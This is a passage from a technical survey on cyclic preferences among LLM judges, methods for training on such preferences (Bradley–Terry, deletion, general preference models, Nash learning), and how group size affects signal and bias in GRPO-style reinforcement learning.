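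| Judge | Cyclic triples | Documents with at least one cycle | Cyclic triples in the worst document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 33.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 46.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 50.0% | 30.4% |

On other qualities, such as fluency, up to 67% of documents had a cycle. On the document where Mistral was least consistent, 17 of 56 triples were cyclic, more than the 14 expected from coin flips. Reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove all cycles didn't consistently bring the rankings closer to human ones. Gupta and Kumar recommend reporting how many documents have a cycle as well as the average rate, because the average doesn't show the few documents on which a judge is very inconsistent.

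A cycle doesn't rule out a best response. Liu, Long and colleagues give an example with four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats all three.

### How the baseline changes a ranking

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied how inconsistent verdicts affect model rankings. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare every pair of 20 models on their answers to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions. For selected trios, they also used GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge. The judge saw each pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its preferences.

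Their headline rates count a preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. A triple then fails the test if, for example, A beats B and B beats C but A and C tie. Without this rule, almost all the failures disappear:

| Quality gaps between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both large | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
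| Large, then small | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Small, then large | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Both small | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo often chose an answer because of its position, so averaging over both orders produced many ties. Position also explains most of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles. In the trio with two small gaps, 22 of its 23 cycles included at least one verdict that flipped when the answers changed places. Asking the model to reason before deciding made its verdicts more stable when the answers were reordered but raised the number of cycles to 47.

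No three models formed a cycle when results were averaged over all the instructions. One cycle appeared, among Qwen1.5-72B, Yi-34B and Claude 3 Opus, when the researchers used a single call in random order for each comparison. These models' win rates against each other were all close to 50%, where noise most easily creates a cycle.

A model's rank can depend on which opponent it is compared with. AlpacaEval normally ranks models by their win rate against one fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of models kept the same rank in every ranking. On average, 61% of models had the same rank in any two of the rankings. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, for example, split their direct comparisons evenly. Against Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o won 68% of comparisons and GPT-4-Turbo won 67%, but against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o won 68% and GPT-4-Turbo won 72%.

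Choosing a baseline is an extreme case of choosing the sampling distribution $\mu$, because every comparison is against the same opponent. Some of the changes in rank are probably also due to noise, since a gap of one percentage point between models is within the sampling error for 805 instructions.

A round robin spreads each model's comparisons evenly over all opponents, and a Bradley–Terry fit then turns the results into a ranking. The researchers checked these rankings against Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous models' answers. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 100% when two rankings put every pair in the same order.

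| Method | No correction for length | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed baseline | 63.2% | 82.1% |
| Round robin | 68.4% | 86.3% |

Twenty models make 190 pairs. Correcting for answer length reduced the number of pairs in the wrong order from 35 to 17, and switching to a round robin reduced it further to 13, so the judge's preference for long answers caused more errors than the fixed baseline did. The round robin also used ten times as many model pairings as the fixed baseline, and some of its gain may come from the extra data. Pairing each new model with opponents of similar estimated strength did nearly as well, and it needs only about five opponents on a leaderboard of 20.

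### Newer measurements

More recent judges show few cycles when researchers treat unstable verdicts as ties. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini and nano and four open models on 200 school texts and 200 student essays, and counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed with the order of the texts. The rate of true cycles was 0.0% for every judge on both collections. In 3.6% to 29.3% of triples, a judge tied A with B and B with C but chose between A and C. This can be reasonable, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. *TrustJudge* (2025) also traced most inconsistencies to ties.

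Inconsistency of this kind was a poor predictor of how well a judge ranked the texts. Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, its correlation with ranking accuracy was −0.61, which was not statistically significant. The judge's consistency on pairs that humans rated far apart had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy.

Methods that keep every verdict find higher rates of cycles. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* reports an overall rate of 10.8% for Llama-3-8B on two preference datasets. Noisy verdicts could produce about the same rate even with a consistent ranking. If A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time, judging each pair once produces a cycle about 11% of the time. A developer should therefore repeat the comparisons to see whether the cycles persist before removing cyclic examples from training data, as *ELSPR* (2025) proposes.

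The best evidence for something beyond noise comes from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026). Seven open models compared all pairs of 50 items in four tasks, with both orders, four wordings and repeated samples. The researchers tested for strong transitivity, which must hold if a judge has one score per item plus independent noise of the same kind for each. Nearly all the results failed the test, and the failures remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. This rules out a wider class of models than Bradley–Terry, but the test doesn't count cycles. A judge who prefers A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% and A to C 60% has no cycle but would also fail, because strong transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 70%.

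Some failures did form cycles. In the Moral Machine task, which asks whom a runaway car should kill, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted held-out pairs better than a single ranking, especially for moral dilemmas and the half-lives of isotopes. One model's choices can therefore resemble those of a group of people who disagree. But different rankings don't always reflect different values. When comparing city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from one ranking whose errors are correlated across comparisons.

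They also fitted the mixture to people's answers in the original Moral Machine experiment. One ranking, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives at their expense. Such disagreement can produce majority cycles, but neither the fit nor datasets like HH-RLHF, which have one pair of responses for each prompt, can show how often it does. To measure cycles among human labelers, a developer would need several people to each judge all three pairs in a triple more than once.

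## Training on preferences that contain cycles

Suppose a developer has repeated the comparisons enough to rule out noise, and three answers about the carpet still form a cycle. Judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70%, and C to A 90%. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training gives every response a score despite the cycle. The developer could instead delete comparisons until a clear order remains, train a model that can represent the cycle, or look for a mix of responses that no single response beats more than half the time.

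### Two answers from the same preferences

Like DPO, a Bradley–Terry fit matches each response's expected number of wins to its observed number. Let $e_{AB}$ be the observed rate at which A beats B minus the fitted rate, and let $n_{AB}$ be the number of judgments on that pair. Each response takes part in two pairs, so its total comes out right only if the errors in those two pairs cancel. In a triangle this requires

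$$n_{AB}\,e_{AB}=n_{BC}\,e_{BC}=n_{CA}\,e_{CA}.$$

With equal counts, the fit therefore lowers all three win rates by 23.4 percentage points, the amount that makes the three fitted log-odds add up to zero. The fitted model ranks C first, B second and A third, with C 0.14 points above B and 0.69 above A. It gets the majority preference wrong on two of the three pairs.

If the counts differ, the pair with the fewest judgments absorbs most of the error, and the ranking can change:

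| Judgments on C–A, relative to each other pair | A over B | B over C | C over A | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 37% | 47% | 67% | C, B, A |
| One third | 46% | 56% | 48% | B, A, C |
| One tenth | 54% | 64% | 32% | A, B, C |
| *Observed rates* | *60%* | *70%* | *90%* | *none* |

B ranks first once the C–A pair has less than two-thirds as many judgments as each of the other pairs, and A replaces B once it has less than one-fifth as many. Changing the number of judgments per pair can therefore put any of the three first, even if every judge's preferences stay the same.

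A Nash equilibrium avoids this dependence. Imagine two players who each submit a response and win if the judge prefers theirs. An equilibrium is a mix of responses that no opponent can beat more than half the time. In a three-way cycle, the mix must use all three responses, and each must win exactly half its comparisons against the mix. For A, the 10-point lead over B must balance the 40-point deficit against C, so $0.1\,p_B=0.4\,p_C$. For B, $0.2\,p_C=0.1\,p_A$. Together these give

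$$p_A=\tfrac27\approx29\%,\qquad p_B=\tfrac47\approx57\%,\qquad p_C=\tfrac17\approx14\%.$$

C goes from first to last. Each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, so B's large share comes from C's 40-point lead over A. The developer needs an accurate estimate for every pair, but once it has them, the number of judgments per pair no longer matters.

### Deleting the comparisons that cause cycles

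*ELSPR* filters the examples used to train a language-model judge. It starts with verdicts on every pair of responses to a question, with each pair judged in both orders, and draws an arrow for each preference. It then finds groups in which every response can be reached from every other by following the arrows. Within each group, it ranks the responses by their number of wins, treats equal counts as ties, and discards the verdicts that disagree with this ranking.

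The researchers collected answers from 14 models and had Qwen2.5-Max compare them, which took 182 judgments per question. Filtering removed about 20% of the data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge on either the full or the filtered data. Training on the filtered data instead of the full data reduced the share of responses in inconsistent groups from 64.3% to 50.5%, whereas removing a random 20% made little difference. These rates are much higher than the cycle rates in other studies because a tie counts as an arrow in both directions, so one clear preference among several ties can make a whole group count as inconsistent.

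Agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, a gain of about four questions on a test of about 650. The filter clearly makes a judge more consistent, but there is little evidence that it makes the judge more accurate.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph* (earlier titled *Taming the Judge*), use deletion during reinforcement learning. A judge compares every pair of responses sampled for a prompt. A fast approximate algorithm then looks for the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts, and deletes the verdicts that contradict the order it finds. Each response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, and GRPO converts these rewards into advantages.

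Deleting verdicts to break cycles works well for isolated mistakes. Suppose five responses have a true order from A to E, and the judge gets every pair right except that it prefers E to B. Ranking by number of wins would then tie B with C and D with E. Deleting the one wrong verdict restores the full order.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 prompts with Qwen3-32B as the judge. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the model scored 49.1 before training, 52.9 ± 1.1 after training with deletion, and 51.6 ± 1.0 after training with raw win rates. The ranges for the two methods overlap, although deletion also had the better average rank across seven measures. The graph step takes under a millisecond, so nearly all the time is spent judging every pair.

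The method assumes that cycles come mostly from random error. In a real three-way cycle, each response has one win and one loss, so raw win rates give every response an advantage of zero. Deleting a verdict breaks this tie arbitrarily. If the algorithm puts A first, it deletes the verdict that C beats A and gives A an advantage of 1.22 and C −1.22, even though judges prefer C to A 90% of the time.

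A method that uses the margins could instead delete A–B, the closest comparison. Bradley–Terry then fits the other two pairs exactly and ranks B first, but it predicts that B beats A 95% of the time, even though most judges prefer A. If the cycle arose because different qualities decided different comparisons, deletion also removes the evidence that judges care about more than one quality.

A judge that produces fewer cycles can be less accurate. An earlier version of the paper by Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of wording the judge's instructions. The judge was least accurate (76.8%) with the wording that produced the fewest cycles (2.3%), and most accurate (85.7%) with the wording that produced the most (6.7%). Counting cycles therefore isn't enough to decide how much data to delete.

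*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) uses a better criterion. It ranks whole comparison graphs by how many short cycles they contain, fits Bradley–Terry to those with the fewest, and chooses how many graphs to keep by how well the fit predicts held-out verdicts. The noisier of its two judges often did best when more graphs were deleted. The test still favours data that fits a single score, so the developer can't use it to determine whether the deleted cycles were real.

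### Models that can represent a cycle

The simplest way to keep a cycle is to train a network that reads two responses together and predicts which one wins. It can learn any pattern of preferences, but the number of pairs to evaluate grows with the square of the number of responses. General preference models, introduced by Zhang and colleagues, reduce this cost by reading each response once and giving it a short list of numbers instead of a single score. With two numbers, $x$ and $y$, the log-odds that response $i$ beats response $j$ are

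$$s_{ij}=x_i\,y_j-y_i\,x_j .$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two win probabilities add up to one. The formula becomes $x_i-x_j$, which is Bradley–Terry, when every $y$ equals 1. Letting $y$ vary allows the model to represent cycles as well. For example, giving A the numbers (1, 0), B (0, 0.41) and C (−2.09, −2.20) reproduces the 60%, 70% and 90% rates almost exactly.

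*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this approach cannot always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. For example, a fourth response, D, might beat all three members of the cycle. With two numbers per response, each response is an arrow from the origin and beats the arrows less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. The arrows of a cycle go all the way round, so D's arrow cannot beat all three. Longer lists of numbers solve this case, but for any fixed length, there is some cycle for which the lists cannot represent a response that beats every member.

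They therefore add an ordinary score back in:

$$s_{ij}=(r_i-r_j)+v_i^{\top}Wv_j .$$

The first part ranks the responses, and the second, in which $W$ is skew-symmetric, represents cycles. D can then win by having a high enough score. The split resembles HodgeRank's, but here a network learns it from text and can apply it to new responses. In the running example, HodgeRank scores C 0.30 points above B and 1.05 above A, and adds 1.15 to the log-odds of each preference in the cycle. The circular part makes up about 70% of the sum of squared log-odds.

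To test the model, Huang and colleagues built synthetic preferences with three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beats them all. Any single ranking gets at most five of the six pairs right. The combined model learned all six, and learned the dominant response faster than a general preference model with four numbers. The version with two numbers failed, as the theory predicts.

The models' results were much closer on ordinary preference data. The researchers trained each model on the Skywork dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2, where the model usually has to pick one good response out of four.

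| Preference model | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General, two numbers | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| General, four numbers | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Score plus two cyclic numbers | 57.6% | 71.0% |
| Score plus four cyclic numbers | 57.1% | 70.7% |

On the larger model, a plain score does about as well as a general preference model. The combined model leads by less than one point, and removing some of its design features changed the results by similar amounts and sometimes improved them. Most of the benchmark's questions also have a known best answer, so a higher score doesn't show that a model has learned real cycles. The extra numbers may help in ways other than representing cycles. The cyclic part should average zero, but in one trained model its two numbers averaged 0.13 and −0.51, which suggests that it had also learned some of the ordinary ranking.

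Huang and colleagues then used these models to train policies. With the Gemma-2B preference models, the final Arena-Hard win rate was 40.9% with Bradley–Terry, 42.1% with the general model, and 46.8% with the combined model and a new training schedule. In round $t$, the schedule multiplies the score part by $1+1/\sqrt t$ and the cyclic part by $1-1/\sqrt t$. The cyclic part has no weight in the first round, and the score part still has almost four times its weight in the third and last round. The best result is weak evidence that representing cycles helps, because it came from training that relied mainly on a single score.

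A preference model also doesn't determine which policy to train. If the developer maximises the average win rate against an even mix of A, B and C, then A averages 40%, B 53% and C 57%. C still comes first, even though the preference model represents the cycle perfectly.

### Training towards an equilibrium

Nash Learning from Human Feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the policy's goal as well as the preference model. It first fits a model of pairwise win probabilities, then looks for a policy that solves

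$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. In practice, a KL penalty keeps both players close to the reference model. The solution then has the same form as IPO's, except that the opponents come from the trained policy itself:

$$\pi_i\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref},i}\;e^{(P\pi)_i/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that gives A, B and C equal probability, the policy in the example chooses A 20% of the time, B 52% and C 28%. A smaller $\beta$ brings the policy closer to the 29–57–14 split.

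Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without ties or a KL penalty, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when a Condorcet winner exists. Otherwise it mixes at least three responses. They present this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but if 51% of judges prefer one response to every alternative, the equilibrium always produces that response, whatever the other 49% prefer.

They also show that Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses grows. With three labelers whose rankings follow Plackett–Luce, the probability that one exists falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ responses. The small panel causes this, as it does in their result on cycles, so the mixing here reflects sampling error rather than a cycle in the wider population.

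Without a KL penalty, a tiny change in the data can also shift the equilibrium abruptly. If A's win rate against B is 51%, the equilibrium is a mix of 33% A, 66% B and 2% C. At 49%, B beats both others, so the equilibrium is always B. The KL penalty makes this change gradual.

Computing an equilibrium is harder than maximising a reward. The opponents change as the policy changes, and simple update rules may circle instead of settling. Many algorithms therefore guarantee only that the average of all their policies approaches the equilibrium. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, note that getting the latest policy to converge generally requires an extra penalty for moving away from the previous one. Each round then has to sample from a blend of two models' probabilities, which is hard to do exactly. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference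 Optimization* (2026) adds that most analyses treat the win probabilities as known, and few results cover learning them from data.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a model trained with one version of NLHF won 59.8% of comparisons against a model trained with RLHF on a summarisation task. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of handling cycles.

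In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization. In each round, the policy generates several responses, and GPT-4o rates them alongside an answer of its own. The policy then trains with DPO on pairs whose ratings differ widely. Over three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%.

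In the practical method, each response gets a rating on one scale, so the ratings can't form a cycle, and the method loses the theory's guarantee of reaching an equilibrium. Much of the gain seems to come from the teacher, GPT-4o. The win rate fell by 6 to 10 points when Tsai and colleagues removed GPT-4o's answers, removed the pairs carried over from earlier rounds, or kept only pairs that GPT-4o's answer won. Varying the number of sampled responses from one to seven changed the win rate by at most 2.1 points. They ran each setting once. GPT-4o also judged the final comparisons, so some of the improvement may reflect its bias toward responses like its own.

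### Moving from one response to a better one

Koriyama and Liang propose an alternative to the two-player game. Their method, Markov Chain from Human Feedback, starts with a response from the reference model and repeatedly replaces it with one that judges tend to prefer. In one version, the probability of moving from response $i$ to response $j$ is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref},j}\;e^{(P_{ji}-1/2)/\beta}.$$

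The final policy gives each response a probability equal to the share of time the chain spends on it. At $\beta=0.1$, the chain moves from A to C 98% of the time, from C to B 88%, and from B to A 71%. In the long run it spends 28% of its time on A, 39% on B and 33% on C. As $\beta$ shrinks, the chain comes closer to always following the cycle, and the shares approach one-third each regardless of the margins, whereas the equilibrium mix depends on the margins even at very small $\beta$.

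If the exponent is exactly a difference in scores, the chain, NLHF and RLHF with those scores all produce the same policy. If the cyclic part is small, the chain and NLHF still nearly agree. Their first step approximates RLHF with each response's average preference as its reward, and their second step makes most of the correction for cycles. Two steps may therefore be enough, which could save computation. The cycle in the running example is too large for two steps to be enough at $\beta=0.1$, where each step eventually removes only about 22% of the remaining error.

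The chain can also be used to choose the next response when a user is dissatisfied. For the three labelers whose rankings are rotations of each other, the NLHF policy is an even mix of the three responses, so a user who keeps asking for another response needs three tries on average to get their favourite. With a chain that always moves to the response most people prefer to the current one, the user needs two tries on average.

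To run the chain, a developer needs a model that takes one response and samples a preferred replacement with the right probabilities. Koriyama and Liang leave building such a model to future work and report no language-model experiments, so the resources the chain would need in practice are unknown.

### Is a single score good enough?

The table compares the policies for the running example, with an even reference model and $\beta=0.1$ unless stated otherwise. The last two columns show how often the strongest single response would beat each policy. The first is for the case where the 60–70–90 cycle is real. The second is for the case where the cycle is noise and the true preferences are the ones Bradley–Terry fits with equal counts, which make C the best response.

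| Method | A | B | C | Loses if the cycle is real | Loses if it is noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry and RLHF, equal counts | 0.1% | 20% | 80% | 66% | 51% |
| Delete A–B, then RLHF | 0% | 100% | 0% | 60% | 53% |
| Delete C–A, then RLHF | 98% | 2% | 0% | 89% | 66% |
| Average win rate against the reference | 10% | 38% | 52% | 60% | 53% |
| NLHF | 20% | 52% | 28% | 54% | 55% |
| Markov chain | 28% | 39% | 33% | 54% | 56% |
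| Equilibrium without a KL penalty | 29% | 57% | 14% | 50% | 57% |

(The same $\beta$ has a stronger effect on RLHF, which uses log-odds, than on the methods that use win rates.)

Ignoring a real cycle is a worse mistake here than preserving a false one, but real cycles appear to be much rarer than false ones, at least among recent language-model judges. With ten independent verdicts per pair, noise around consistent preferences would produce a misfit this large about 0.6% of the time. Such a misfit is convincing evidence of a cycle in a triple chosen in advance, but a developer who checks one triple for each of 10,000 prompts should expect about 60 false alarms.

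A single score also makes the model's behaviour more consistent. Under the equilibrium policy, someone who asks the same question twice has a 57% chance of getting two different answers. Lowering $\beta$ makes an RLHF policy concentrate on its highest-scoring response, while an equilibrium policy keeps varying its responses as long as there is a cycle with no overall winner. A score is also easier to inspect, because the developer can sort responses by it and look for mistakes at the top. For advice with a correct answer, such as whether bleach damages wool, these advantages probably matter more than representing an occasional cycle.

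A single score is hardest to justify when people want different things, because it hides their disagreement and its top choice may depend on how many judgments each pair happened to receive. A developer can easily test for this dependence by halving the weight on each pair in turn and refitting the scores. In the running example, halving the weight on C–A moves B into first place. If the top response changes like this on an important prompt, the developer should look at the comparisons themselves before training on the scores.

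## Group size, noise and lost signal in group-relative training

GRPO compares every response in a group with every other, so developers don't have to choose pairs. But the model learns nothing from ties. Ties are rare when a reward model gives the scores, but developers often use GRPO on problems with a checkable answer, where a program marks each response 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If all eight attempts at a maths problem are wrong, all 28 comparisons are ties, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. Larger groups are all ties less often but take more compute to generate. Published recommendations range from two responses per prompt to about 70 for hard problems.

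### How often a group is silent

Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, and its $G$ attempts are independent. The group is silent if all the attempts are right or all are wrong:

$$P(\text{silent})=p^G+(1-p)^G .$$

| Success rate | G = 2 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 68% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
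| 5% | 90.5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% | 98% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Very easy prompts are silent as often as very hard ones, so the row for 5% also applies to 95%.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates how common this is in real data, using 215,608 problems from Big-Math, a public collection of maths questions. Llama-3.1-8B had attempted each problem 64 times. With groups of eight, 44% of prompts would give no training signal, compared with 32% for groups of 16 and 17% for groups of 64. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but the assumption makes little difference, since drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gave nearly the same results.

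The model got 11.2% of the problems right either every time or never, so these were counted as giving no signal at any group size. That share is probably slightly too high. A problem with a 1% success rate goes unsolved in 64 attempts about half the time, so with more attempts the model would solve some of the problems it never got right. The figures also come from a fixed model. During training, the policy masters more prompts, and groups in which every answer is right become more common.

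### How large an update a mixed group produces

For each response, let $s_i$ be the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction in which to move the policy's weights to make that response more likely. GRPO multiplies each $s_i$ by the response's advantage and averages over the group. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, the result simplifies to

$$\frac1G\sum_i A_i s_i=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

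where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the averages over the correct and the incorrect responses, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the same form. It holds for the first update after sampling, before clipping and the KL penalty have any effect.

If one response in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. The update is then 0.33 times the contrast between right and wrong responses. This multiplier is largest, at 0.5, when half the responses are correct, and it is zero when all are correct or all are wrong.

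The contrast has the same average whatever $k$ is, so group size affects only the average length of the update, not its direction. In very large groups, $\sigma$ settles at $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For a prompt with a 5% success rate, this limit is 0.218, but the average $\sigma$ in groups of eight is only 0.117, or 54% of the limit. Although 66% of these groups are silent, the loss is only 46% because the groups that contain a correct answer produce updates that average about 1.6 times the length at the limit.

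Bay and Yearick turn this into a rule for choosing $G$. To bring the average update within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its large-group length, a developer needs roughly

$$G\ge\frac{1}{8\,\varepsilon\,p(1-p)} .$$

The formula is too low for very easy and very hard prompts. For a 5% success rate and a 95% target it gives 53, when the exact answer is 69. The exact sizes are:

| Success rate | 90% of the limit | 95% | 99% |
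|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 11 | 51 |
| 30% or 70% | 9 | 14 | 61 |
| 10% or 90% | 22 | 36 | 144 |
| 5% or 95% | 42 | 69 | 273 |

These group sizes show how closely a small group imitates a large one, not which size trains the best model. If every prompt fell short by the same fraction, a higher learning rate would make up the difference. But a learning rate can't correct for differences between prompts. Groups of eight reach 93% of the limit on prompts with a 50% success rate and 54% on prompts with a 5% success rate, so they give hard prompts relatively less weight than large groups do.

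This imbalance comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which also changes the training objective. If a developer only subtracts the group mean, the average update in groups of eight is exactly 7/8 of its large-group length for every prompt, regardless of difficulty. Silent groups still waste computation and make the updates noisier, but the mixed groups compensate for them on average.

### Is the advantage biased?

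Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that small groups give systematically biased estimates of advantage on hard and easy prompts. They mostly analyse the version without division, which estimates a response's advantage as its reward minus the group mean. The true advantage is the reward minus $p$, the prompt's success rate. For a correct answer to a prompt with a 5% success rate, the true advantage is 0.95, but the average estimate among groups of eight that aren't silent is 0.83.

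Their own formula shows where the gap comes from:

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{correct, not silent}]=\frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1-p^{\,G-1}} .$$

With $p=0.05$ and $G=8$, the second fraction differs from 0.95 by less than one part in a billion. The remaining factor, 7/8, appears because the group mean includes the response's own reward. It is the same for every prompt, and a developer can remove it by comparing each response with the average of the other seven or by raising the learning rate by a seventh.

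Wrong answers on this prompt have a true advantage of −0.05, but when silent groups are left out they average −0.145, nearly three times the penalty. Most wrong answers to a hard prompt are in silent groups, where their advantage is zero, so their average over all groups is only −0.044, again 7/8 of the true value. Yang and colleagues state that the group mean is an unbiased estimate of $p$ when nothing is left out. The bias they describe exists only after conditioning on groups that aren't silent.

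Their theorem also predicts the group mean from a known success rate, but during training the developer sees the group mean and has to estimate the success rate. Yang and colleagues collected some data on this from prompts that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had answered correctly exactly once in eight attempts. They took 50 such prompts from each of two datasets and tried each prompt 128 times. The success rate was below one in eight for 24 of the 50 prompts in one dataset and 15 of the 50 in the other, so the group mean overstated the success rate in fewer than half the cases.

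Dividing by the standard deviation reintroduces a shortfall that doesn't depend on conditioning. At a 5% success rate, the true normalised advantage of a correct answer is 4.36, but a group of eight gives at most 2.65 and 2.35 on average. That average is 54% of the true value, the same figure as for the average update. So GRPO with small groups does underweight rare correct answers relative to its large-group limit, though for a different reason from the one in the paper's main theorem.

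### Replacing silent groups

DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards silent groups, in which every response gets the same reward, and keeps generating until the batch is full of mixed ones. If 44% of groups are silent, as with Big-Math, filling a batch with mixed groups of eight takes about 1.8 times as many responses as it would if no groups were discarded.

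DAPO trains only on groups that provide a learning signal, so the conditional bias may harm it, depending on what replaces the groups it discards.

If each filtered-out prompt is replaced by a new one drawn at random, filtering doesn't change the balance between prompts. A prompt with a 5% success rate passes the filter 34% of the time, and when it does, its average update is 1/0.34 times as long as its average over all groups, so the two factors cancel. A filtered batch gives an update with the same average direction as an unfiltered one, but about 1.8 times as long and with less noise relative to its length. A bigger batch would have much the same effect.

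If the developer instead redraws the same prompt until it gives a mixed group, the factors don't cancel. A prompt with a 5% success rate then counts about three times as much as it would without filtering, while a prompt with a 50% success rate counts the same. The developer may want to prioritize hard prompts this way, but it takes more compute. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts with Big-Math's spread of difficulty. The version that replaced silent groups improved the hardest quarter of prompts fastest, but it generated 3.5 times as many responses, with the extra ones concentrated on the easiest and hardest prompts. The simulation gave each prompt its own single adjustable number, so it left out the way progress on one prompt would help with others in a language model.

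### Giving rare answers more weight

Yang and colleagues propose a correction called History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). It keeps a running estimate of the policy's overall accuracy and compares each group's success rate with it. In a group that does worse than the running estimate, correct answers count for more and wrong answers for less; in a group that does better, the reverse. The multiplier is

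$$\lambda\,e^{\pm M},$$

where $M$ is the distance between the group's success rate and the running estimate, and $\lambda$ is a constant.

HA-DW improved the average score on five maths benchmarks for all nine combinations of three models and three training algorithms, by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points. In the most thoroughly tested case, Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and groups of eight, the average rose from 46.5% to 48.7%. Across five repeated runs, the gains on every benchmark were well beyond the variation between runs. Doubling the group size to 16 instead raised the average to only 47.0%. HA-DW produces longer answers, but it still scored 1.5 points higher when both methods had the same budget of 120 million generated tokens.

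These gains are solid, but it is hard to credit them to removing bias. Suppose the running estimate is 50% and one response in eight is correct. At $\lambda=1.3$, the best setting in the experiments, the correct answer's advantage rises from 0.875 to 1.65. No true advantage can exceed 1, so the corrected figure is further from the truth than the original. The settings also list filtering as off in every run, including the DAPO ones, so silent groups stayed in the batches and the bias that comes from leaving them out could not build up.

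More than half of HA-DW's gain depended on the constant $\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$ the average was 47.4%, and with $\lambda=0.5$ it was 46.5%, no better than plain GRPO. This is puzzling because multiplying every advantage by the same number should do little here, since the AdamW optimizer largely cancels such changes of scale and the loss had no KL term. HA-DW seems to work because it favours rare correct answers, and perhaps through some interaction with the training settings that nobody has isolated.

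### More responses or more prompts

So far the group size has mattered through silence and average update length. It also affects noise. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, start from the fact that GRPO's update, without the division, is an average over pairs. With leave-one-out means, each pair of responses $i$ and $j$ contributes

$$\tfrac12\,(s_i-s_j)(r_i-r_j),$$

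where $r$ is the reward. Statisticians call an average of this kind a U-statistic, and have studied it since Wassily Hoeffding introduced it in 1948. In a group of eight with one correct answer, 7 of the 28 pairs have different rewards and contribute something; with four correct answers, 16 do. Each pair gives the right update on average, so even a group of two is unbiased. A larger group only makes the average less noisy.

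Hoeffding's theory splits the noise into parts. For a batch of $B$ prompts with $G$ responses each, the mean squared error of the update is

$$\frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{B}+\frac{V_{\text{resp}}}{BG}+O\!\left(\frac{1}{BG^2}\right).$$

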